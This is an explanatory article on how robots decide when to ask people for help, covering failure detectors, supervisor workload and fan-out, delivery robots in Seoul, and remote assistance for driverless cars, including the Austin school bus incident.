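SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that the person would move it differently. LazyDAgger failed in nine attempts even though help was available, so being able to ask doesn't prevent failure if the robot asks at the wrong moments. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 of its attempts, which is encouraging, but 20 is a small number. A robot that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

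In a further test, ten people each helped three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, they answered an average of 7.9 requests and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10.0 requests and 5.1 tasks with LazyDAgger. People also found more pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger (33 against 21), so better-timed questions helped both the people and the robots. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable round four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 15 attempts with help available.

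A budget protects the supervisor's time, but the number of dangerous situations doesn't depend on how busy the supervisor is. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer people are available. The inspection robot would then ask less often at night, when nobody is nearby to notice a fall.

KnowNo and ThriftyDAgger also assume that the person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption for a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces. They trained their software on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would result from a person's intervention. During training, an unanswered request counted as justified if the robot stayed stuck and as unnecessary if it got moving again by itself.

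They compared this with other methods, including a fixed alarm that sounded when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or found no new ground in 10 seconds. In simulation and with a physical robot, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and cut unnecessary alerts. It also gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. In terms of the asking rule, the software estimates the person's chance of a wrong answer as well as the robot's chance of error.

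### Detecting failure in general-purpose policies

Vision-language-action models are general-purpose policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They don't produce a list of plans to choose from, so KnowNo's method can't be applied directly. They also need help often. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

A robot that asked a question whenever its policy's confidence was low would be asking almost at random. Confidence here means the probability the policy assigns to the movement it has chosen. *SAFE* tested how well several such measures separated failed attempts from successful ones. A score of 100 means that every failed attempt got a higher warning score than every successful one, and 50 is no better than tossing a coin. On simulated tasks that the detectors had not seen, the confidence measures averaged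 between 54 and 62. For OpenVLA, a widely used policy, they scored 50 to 54.

*SAFE* proposes a detector that uses the policy's internal state instead. A small second network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turns the numbers in the last layer of the policy's network into a running estimate of failure. On the same unfamiliar tasks, the detector averaged 77 to 78, so the policy's internal state holds information about failure that its stated confidence doesn't. The detector adds less than a thousandth of a second to each step, while methods that compare ten possible movements slow the policy by half or more.

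An alarm also has to come early enough. In simulation, the *SAFE* detector could raise the alarm early in an attempt, sometimes before the moment people marked as the failure. In two examples from a real arm, it raised the alarm only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. Asking a person at that point can keep the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it can't prevent the drop. *FailureSpot* (2026) tests whether a detector can find the moment when the robot first clearly went off course, which people marked by going through each recording frame by frame.

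Other recent detectors combine two kinds of evidence. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if the robot's movements become erratic or if a second measure exceeds its limit. The second measure doesn't depend on erratic behaviour and can warn earlier. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether the policy's planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing, to catch robots that stall or drift while their plans stay consistent.

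### Confident and wrong

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure will go ahead when it is confident but wrong. These are its most dangerous errors, because no confidence threshold catches them.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on simulated tasks that made no sense, such as moving an object that wasn't there or doing something physically impossible. The policies completed the original task at least 17 percentage points less often than when the instruction was valid. This drop doesn't show that they had detected the problem. When a policy failed a task it could do under normal conditions, the robot often still headed for the original target. In all eight policies, the first 20 movements remained similar to those of the normal task.

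Hou and colleagues also tried telling the policies to check whether the task made sense and to hold back if it didn't. This didn't reliably help, and some policies did worse on valid tasks. The benchmark measured only movements, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained to ask questions would have asked. It does show that a robot's failure to finish an impossible job is poor evidence that it recognised the job as impossible.

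Engineers can try to make the confidence figures more accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied calibration, or how closely a policy's stated confidence matches its success rate. They found mismatches and proposed correcting them by averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and by rescaling it separately for each part of the movement. *VLAConf* (2026) measures how well a situation matches successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert that measure into a probability of success.

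Good calibration alone isn't enough for a robot to decide when to ask. Suppose the inspection robot is wrong in 5% of its decisions and estimates a 5% chance of error every time. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they never reach the 7% threshold, so the robot never asks. If all its errors happen on wet floors, a useful estimate would be high on wet floors and close to zero elsewhere.

The guarantees that come with failure detectors can also be misleading. *SAFE* uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold, but calibrates only on successful attempts. If the user chooses 10%, it guarantees that at most 10% of successful attempts will set off a false alarm. This guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

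### When conditions change

KnowNo's guarantee and *SAFE*'s both assume that new situations resemble those used for calibration. Suppose the plant marks its 400 examples during the day, and the robot then works at night. Poor light could lower the scores of the right options, so more of them fall below the cut-off. The software would keep using the same cut-off, with no way to detect from the calculation that the guaranteed 85% no longer held.

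*When Environments Shift* (2026) reports that conformal safety guarantees "collapse" after such a change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) ties the loss of coverage specifically to how far the pattern of the robot's errors has shifted. If the robot starts farther from obstacles but goes wrong in the same kinds of places as before, the guarantee largely holds.

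In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how much the *SAFE* detector's performance fell when conditions changed. They calibrated it under one set of conditions and then tested it on a real robot arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures that set off an alarm. A perfect score is 1.

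| Detector | Real arm, π0 policy | Real arm, π0-FAST policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| *SAFECAST* | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With the π0 policy, the *SAFE* detector did much worse than a rule that predicts failure every time. That rule's score implies that about 58% of the attempts failed. If *SAFE*'s score of 0.41 had come from a single alarm threshold, the detector would have missed between 56% and 74% of the failures. This range is only a rough guide because the published score is an average over nine thresholds. Still, any miss rate near it would make the detector a poor basis for deciding when to ask. Always predicting failure would not help either, because the robot would ask on every attempt.

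*SAFECAST* adds attempts with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. For the π0 policy, the same rough calculation gives a miss rate between 36% and 63%. In simulation, both detectors beat the rule that always predicts failure, so the *SAFE* detector's poor result with π0 may partly reflect that policy or the small number of real attempts for training. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes that nobody thought to include.

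Other fixes adjust the threshold as conditions change. *When Environments Shift* measures an observable quantity, such as traffic density, and generates artificial data to match it. The method has kept simulated robots safe under several such changes, but someone has to know in advance which quantity to measure. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) recalibrates while the robot works, using occasional feedback from a person. If the person gives feedback only when the robot asks, the recalibration can't account for mistakes the robot makes when it is confident enough not to ask.

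### Questions that don't depend on confidence

Designers can also decide in advance on some points where the robot must ask. *Assistron* (2026) lets a vision-language-action model move an arm towards an object, and passes control to the person when the arm begins delicate contact with it. The stage of the task triggers this handover, however confident the policy is. The inspection robot could likewise always ask before entering a room that isn't on its normal round. Such questions take up the person's attention even when the robot is right, so they suit rare decisions with serious consequences.

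The plant could estimate how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask by checking a random sample of those decisions. Somebody would inspect the route in person instead of relying on the robot's pictures. If 300 such checks found no errors, the plant could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions the robot made without asking were wrong. It would have to start counting again after a change to the lighting, the layout or the robot's software.

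## Workload when one person supervises several robots

When one person supervises several robots, even a well-timed question from one can keep the others waiting. The number of robots that one person can supervise at once, called fan-out, depends mainly on how long each robot can operate without help and how long the person takes to help it.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably well while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives the usual formula for combining the two, which researchers first developed for ground robots.

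Suppose an inspection robot works for 240 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. The robot's full cycle lasts 260 seconds and takes up 20 seconds of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can fit 13 robots into one cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

fan-out = 240 / 20 + 1 = 13

The "plus one" is the robot that the supervisor is helping while the other twelve work alone.

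With 13 robots, the supervisor is busy all the time, and the sum works only if each robot needs help at the exact moment the supervisor finishes with the one before. Real requests come at irregular times. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives these figures:

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait in the queue |
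|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 8 seconds |
| 9 | 64% | 21 seconds |
| 13 | 85% | 48 seconds |

When one person supervises 13 robots, each robot waits an average of 48 seconds for 20 seconds of help, even though the supervisor is idle 15% of the time.

Both calculations assume that the robots run into trouble independently. A network fault in a warehouse could stop 20 robots at once. If each needed 20 seconds of attention, the last would wait more than six minutes. Neglect time depends on what performance the owner considers acceptable. One person can supervise more robots if the owner accepts a robot standing still for a minute.

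### The 70% threshold

Designers often plan for a supervisor to be busy no more than 70% of the time. In the example, 70% of 13 is 9.1, so the limit falls to 9 robots.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In one, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness dropped significantly when one person managed 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, and the researchers proposed 70% as a threshold for predicting such a drop.

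The threshold depends on what counts as busy. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, counted people as busy while they identified targets, set search areas, compared plans, approved weapon launches or answered messages. People who were only watching the map for problems counted as idle. A supervisor logged as busy 70% of the time may therefore have very little attention to spare. Cummings and Mitchell add that a single percentage doesn't distinguish between kinds of work, such as making a decision and carrying it out.

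The general trend is better established than the exact figure. NEI Magazine looked to drone research for lessons on running several small nuclear reactors with fewer staff. It reports that team size had a notable effect in nearly all the studies, with performance declining as the number of drones per team grew.

### Robots that wait

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor attends to a robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell identify three reasons why a robot may have to wait:

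- The supervisor is attending to the robot but is still working out what to do. This wait is already part of the interaction time.
- The supervisor is busy with another robot, so this one waits in a queue.
- The supervisor has not noticed that the robot needs help.

They add the second and third waits to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the inspection robot waits an average of 40 seconds each time, the estimate is 240 / (20 + 40) + 1, or 5 robots instead of 13.

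Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in their MIT experiment with four simulated drones per person. Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the person decided what to do, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds because the person had not noticed that a drone needed attention. These averages appear to be totals for each half-hour mission. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quiet mission and 72% in the busy one. Typically, the person forgot to arm and fire, leaving a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a danger area.

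For the busy mission, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help the computer gave. The group that received timetable recommendations had unusually long queues, and Cummings and Mitchell conclude that its members were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

The experimenters could not directly observe whether a person had noticed a problem, so they counted a wait as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the person was not engaged in any task. Some of those people may have been studying the screen and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that mouse clicks don't show when somebody has grasped a new problem. The percentages are also rough because each group had only three people.

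The revised formula can also be misleading about the supervisor's workload. With five robots and 40-second waits, the supervisor would spend 100 seconds of each 300-second cycle helping robots and be free for the rest, so a sixth robot would not necessarily overload the supervisor. The formula gives a cautious limit on how many robots a person with those lapses can keep working properly. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit, not a prediction.

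The formula also understates how much the cause of a wait matters. In the queueing calculation, five robots each wait only about 8 seconds for a busy supervisor, so most of a 40-second wait would come from nobody noticing that the robot needed attention. A second supervisor would help little, but a clear alarm might remove most of the delay.

### How approval, veto and override change the estimate

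When a robot needs approval before acting, its neglect time (how long it can work without attention) ends at every proposal. With a veto window, the robot waits only for the countdown, but checking each proposal properly takes the supervisor just as long as it does with approval. When the supervisor relies on overriding the robots, they have to keep looking at them to notice when something is wrong.

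Suppose again that the inspection robot needs 20 seconds of help after every 240 seconds of work. Under approval, it also makes four proposals in that time, and the supervisor spends 10 seconds judging each one. With a veto window, each proposal has a 10-second countdown, and the supervisor checks only two of the four. Under override, the supervisor looks at each robot ten times while it works, for two seconds each time. Dividing the length of the cycle by the supervisor's time gives the fan-out:

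| Arrangement | Cycle | Supervisor's time | Fan-out | Fan-out at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help on request only | 260 s | 20 s | 13 | 9 |
| Approval | 300 s | 60 s | 5 | 3 |
| Veto window, half checked | 300 s | 40 s | 7 | 5 |
| Override, with regular glances | 260 s | 40 s | 6 | 4 |

The veto window allows more robots than approval here only because the supervisor ignores half the proposals. If the supervisor ignored all of them, the estimate would rise to 15. Fan-out measures how many robots one person can keep running, whether or not that person catches the robots' mistakes, so these figures don't conflict with the advantage that Ruff and her co-authors found for approval with up to four drones.

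The figure for override is probably too optimistic, because getting oriented before a takeover would make the interaction longer than 20 seconds. A supervisor who saves time by not glancing at the robots will miss more problems.

In the MIT experiment, Cummings and Mitchell expected drones to wait less in the veto group. People in that group spent less time on decisions than those with a table or a plain timeline, but they failed to notice some drones that needed a new route or target. The time those drones spent waiting reduced the group's estimated fan-out by 36%. The veto window saved people from answering routine proposals but didn't alert them to problems outside those proposals.

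### How often should a planner offer a new plan?

When software plans for a whole group of robots, the supervisor may have to judge one proposal after another even if every robot is working well. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an MIT simulator whose planner needed less than a second to produce a plan for four vehicles and ten tasks. No person can assess plans that quickly, so designers have to limit how often the software offers one.

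Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds in that simulator. As in the MIT experiment with adjustable aims, a light and a sound announced each better plan, and people could accept, reject or change it. They could also ask for a new plan at any time. The vehicles kept following the last approved plan until people approved a new one, so a slow answer didn't stop them.

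When the planner prompted people more often, their workload rose and the whole system performed worse. People who ignored the prompts and kept replanning on their own schedule had a higher workload and performed worse than those who worked with the prompts. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating.

Clare and colleagues then gave 29 people a dial for setting the interval themselves, anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, with the option of switching the prompts off. Everyone completed three 15-minute missions, each starting at a different interval:

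| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average interval during the mission | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | Fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | More targets found and tracked than at 30 seconds |

With the dial, people were about equally busy in all three missions, so it protected them from the extra workload that fast prompts had caused in the first experiment. But starting at a 30-second interval still led to worse results, even though people opened new plans about equally often on average whatever the starting interval. The workload the experimenters measured therefore can't explain the worse results. Frequent prompts may have distracted people from finding targets even when they didn't open the plan, but the experiment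 didn't test this.

People also tended to stay close to the interval between plans that they started with. Designers who let supervisors adjust this interval therefore still have to choose the starting value carefully, because many supervisors will never change it. The best interval will vary with the job. A simulated combat mission changes much faster than the nightly round of a chemical plant, where a new plan every 45 seconds would be far too frequent.

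Limiting the number of plans makes more sense than removing the person. Cummings, How and colleagues report that people guiding the planner improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but not on tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. This suggests that the supervisor should decide where to search and the software should work out the routes.

### Two hundred searchers

A person cannot approve the movements of hundreds of robots one at a time. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) simulated a wilderness search in which each participant had ten minutes to find five missing people with 200 robots. The robots found objects on the ground, and the participant judged whether each one came from a missing person's backpack.

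Hardin and Goodrich studied robots that could either sweep a wide area, choosing where to go next, or search closely around a promising object. They compared three ways of deciding which a robot should do. In the first, the robots decided, and the supervisor only sorted the objects. In the second, only the supervisor could change what the robots did, and a robot that finished its assigned area stopped to wait for orders. In the third, mixed initiative, the supervisor could redirect robots at any time, but robots without orders chose their own work.

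The first experiment, with 12 people, found no significant difference between the three on the main measures, which were the number of people found and the probability of success. The second, with 18 people, did:

| | Robots decide | Supervisor decides | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on probability of success | Third | Second | First (about 57%) |
| Rank on missing people found | Third | Joint first | Joint first |
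| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time robots stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to sort an object (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Probability of success here combines the chance that a missing person is in the area searched with the chance that a searcher passing through would detect them. Mixed initiative clearly outperformed leaving the decisions to the robots, which covered the most ground but spent too much time in unlikely places. Compared with the supervisor deciding alone, it mostly saved the supervisor time. The robots never stood idle and the supervisor sorted objects faster, but the two arrangements tied on the number of people found.

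Between the experiments, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers slower and halved their chance of detecting an object. They acknowledge that this made the simulation less realistic and human guidance more important. In the first experiment, which had better sensors, the robots' own wide sweep worked well enough that the main measures showed no difference. Mixed initiative is therefore most useful when the person has information about where to look that the robots lack.

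Supervisors also often sent robots a long way when others were closer. With 200 robots, this waste mattered little because the rest kept searching. A supervisor with three robots who sent one on a long detour would lose a third of the team. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that large mixed-initiative teams need robots that can make progress without waiting for a person, and an interface that lets the person quickly see and change what many robots are doing.

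### Too little to do

An idle supervisor may not be ready to respond, so it is risky to treat idle time as spare capacity, as the fan-out formula does. A supervisor with one inspection robot would be busy for 20 seconds in every 260 and idle for about 92% of the time. In the MIT experiment, the long unnoticed waits occurred, by definition, while people were not engaged in any task, and they made up most of the waiting even in the quiet mission.

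In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied people during a long, quiet mission with several simulated vehicles and an automated planner. They were distracted most of the time, and their attention declined from hour to hour. They also found things to do and were busy much longer than the mission required. People who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets.

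Hart's participants, who had little to do, did better on some measures and worse on others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload. One likely reason is that the planner handled most of the mission, so a few minutes of distraction usually did little harm. A score for a whole mission can also obscure a single slow response, which may matter most to a plant whose robot needs help once a night.

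Hart cites a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight whose pilots overshot their destination by 150 miles. Drone crews face similar conditions on quiet missions that last 8 to 12 hours. When something finally happens, the supervisor has to remember what the robot was doing and find the right display before starting on the problem. This makes the interaction time longer than it would be for someone who had helped the same robot five minutes earlier.

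Giving people more work can help, but only if the work keeps their attention on the robots. Busier participants in Hart's experiment did better at searching and at destroying targets, but their interventions made it harder for the automation to track targets. In the experiment with the dial, people who started with a prompt every 120 seconds chose, on average, to be prompted more often. Clare and colleagues suggest they may have been bored.

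Someone who supervises well on a busy shift may do poorly on a quiet one. In the replanning experiment by Cummings, Clare and Hart, participants with video game experience worked better with the planner, but in Hart's long mission, gaming experience was associated with worse performance at destroying hostile targets. Some of Hart's best performers stayed engaged by concentrating intensely, while others switched their attention between the mission and other things.

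### Delivery robots in Seoul

Delivery companies now run fleets at robot-to-operator ratios that researchers once tested only in simulators. On 2 December 2026, Woowa Brothers, which operates the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, announced results for its pavement robots in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention and that one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025.

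Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. That alone could let one person supervise 16 to 24 robots instead of two or three, if the robots made deliveries at the same rate and each intervention took as long as before.

According to the Korean report *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), each operator at first had to watch two or three robots on screen continuously, but by April 2026 was supervising more than ten. The monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs help, so they no longer have to watch every robot. In the invented example above, the same change would raise the fan-out from 6 to 13. With this change, operators may also miss a mistake that the robot itself does not detect.

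The 99.2% figure measures the share of distance the robots travel by themselves, not how busy the operators are. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which implies about 56 more with human help, or just under two kilometres a day. At a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, an operator would spend less than half an hour of the 14-hour working day on that distance. But a robot covers no distance while it is stuck at a kerb and an operator works out what to do, so the true workload could be much higher.

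The number of robots per operator is hard to interpret, as is Waymo's ratio of remote staff to cars. The Seoul fleet has about 20 robots, so one person can now cover nearly all of it. If the fleet travelled 7,000 kilometres a month at the same walking pace, an average of only about four robots would be moving at any time during working hours. More would be out on deliveries, since robots also stop at crossings and wait for customers, and more would be moving when orders peak. An operator supervising 20 robots may therefore have only a handful that could need help in the next minute.

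These figures come from the company and don't include how long a robot waits for an answer, how long each intervention takes or how often a robot fails to ask for help when it should. According to the headline of Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but Lee's report, the source of the Seoul figures, doesn't include that claim.

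Rojas also reports on Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 delivery robots. In December 2026, Serve announced that a new learned driving model had cut supervisor interventions by a third in an early rollout. If the robots do the same amount of work, a third fewer interventions means each robot runs one and a half times as long between them. In the earlier example, neglect time would rise from 240 to 360 seconds and fan-out from 13 to 19. But software tends to eliminate the easy interventions first. If the remaining ones took an average of 30 seconds instead of 20, fan-out would be back at 13.

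## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are now the largest public deployment of robots that request decisions from people. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 3,000 cars in February 2026, while Baemin's fleet in Seoul has about 20 robots. Each Waymo car could send a question to a person while in traffic. The industry calls this remote assistance because the person gives advice from a distance and the vehicle keeps control of its own driving.

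Much of the public evidence about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator for Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent the same questions to seven companies, and all seven replied. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it sends a request for help.

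### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that is unloading across its lane. The car's software sends a request for help, which it may do even when it could confidently carry on alone. A matching system passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path round the lorry. Simpler requests include checking whether the car is empty or clean.

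The software keeps control of the car and keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo states in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If the agent answers first, the software can use or reject the answer. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

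In a case Waymo has shown on video, a remote agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into its path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

This arrangement differs from both plain approval and a veto window. If the software resolves the question before the agent answers, the agent's silence has no effect and nobody checks what the car does. Otherwise the car needs the agent's answer, much as it would under approval, but may still not act on it.

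### What the seven companies allow

The companies differ in how much their staff can do. The delays below come from the letters and from answers to follow-up questions reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay (milliseconds) | If nobody answers or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
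| May Mobility | Suggest a choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140, at worst 500 | Not given |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Car moves to a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | Car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, and drive it slowly as a last resort | Not given | Not given |
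| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Car keeps deciding for itself, and pulls over if it can't keep a stable link |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | At worst 333 | Car can pull over by itself |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to having a person approve actions before the car takes them. A May Mobility vehicle requests help when a choice might take it outside the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance, so at least some requests depend on the kind of action and not only on the software's confidence. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who can approve it or suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage.

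Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive cars remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla reserves this for cars stuck in a bad place that would otherwise have to wait for somebody to come and move them. Waymo has a more limited tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

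Delay matters most when a person is driving remotely, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. They particularly criticise Waymo's longer delay from the Philippines, where about half its agents work. But an extra tenth of a second each way adds little to the seconds an agent takes to look and answer. A car at 35 mph covers less than 2 metres in a tenth of a second and nearly 80 metres in five seconds. A moving car therefore has to check the scene again when the answer arrives, wherever the agent is.

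Working conditions vary at least as much as delays. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours and must take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, so these differences could affect their answers more than a slower connection does. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can withdraw cars from service when too few people are available to help them. No other company mentions this in its letter.

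### Seventy agents and an unknown number of questions

About 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any moment in February, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), and weekly rides have risen from 400,000 to more than half a million. To keep the February ratio with 4,250 cars, Waymo would need about 99 agents on duty. If it still had 70, each would cover about 61 cars.

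The website Human Progress argues that having 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles shows that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human help. The ratio does rule out continuous remote driving, but the cars could still request help often. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides. If they were busy 70% of the time and each request took ten seconds, they could answer about seven requests per ride. The true figure may be far lower, especially since some agents spend their time on collisions and calls with the police.

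All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it says requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages show that its cars have got better at handling these obstacles, but not how often they need help.

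The number of requests alone would be a poor measure of safety, because a car that often requests help may just be programmed to be cautious. It would be more useful to know how often agents answer wrongly and how often cars reject those wrong answers, since together these determine how often a car acts on a mistake. Waymo scores its agents on correctness as well as speed, so it probably has data on how often they answer wrongly.

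### A school bus in Austin

One wrong answer from a remote assistant to a driverless car has become public. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The street has two lanes each way and no barrier between the two directions. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

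The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The prompt combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "no" could apply to either. It also left out what the car would do with the answer. An agent who has to decide whether a car may drive past a bus has a reason to look for children. The agent in Michigan only had to describe the scene, and may not have thought of the answer as permission for the car to go.

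The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, which anyone judging the agent needs to know. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car, but traffic in the lane between them could have hidden the arms for a moment. The lights would have looked dark in a still picture taken between two flashes. The agent's answer would be much harder to excuse if the agent had a clear live view.

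Four vehicles had passed the bus by the time the agent answered. An agent who saw them might have assumed that the bus's signals were off, since drivers are supposed to stop when they are on. That would be a reasonable guess on most streets, but all four drivers were breaking the law. The NTSB has not published the agent's account, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Why the car accepted the answer

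All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Markey's staff think the Austin case casts doubt on this. They ask whether the agent had a US driving licence, whether the picture arrived late, and why the car followed the answer anyway.

The first two questions probably matter less than the third. The agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas agents lack US licences. The typical delay from Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus kept its stop arms out the whole time.

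The third question has a likely answer, though the NTSB has not confirmed it. A car can reject a suggested path when its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way, and Waymo says it tests in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. In Austin, the agent's "no" was a statement about the bus, not a path, and the car had requested the same information it needed to recognize a wrong reply. A car that accepted the "no" would have found the way ahead clear.

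Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 7%

A car that sets off whenever the chance of wrongly passing the bus is below 10% would go. If it also weighed the consequences, it would go only if wrongly passing the bus were less than about 13 times as bad as needlessly waiting longer. Hitting a child is far more than 13 times as bad as a short delay, so the car should have stayed where it was.

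Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car passes a possible school bus. The car might wait until its own sensors show the stop arms folded, or until a second remote agent agrees with the first. A second agent looking at the same poor picture could repeat the mistake, so the prompt should also include an "I can't tell" option and separate questions about the lights and the stop arms.

### After the software fix

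Waymo had already changed its software because of a fault involving school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before its lights were off or its arm was in. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. In Austin the car did stop, and it moved only after the agent's answer, so the new software may have worked as intended until remote assistance caused the error.

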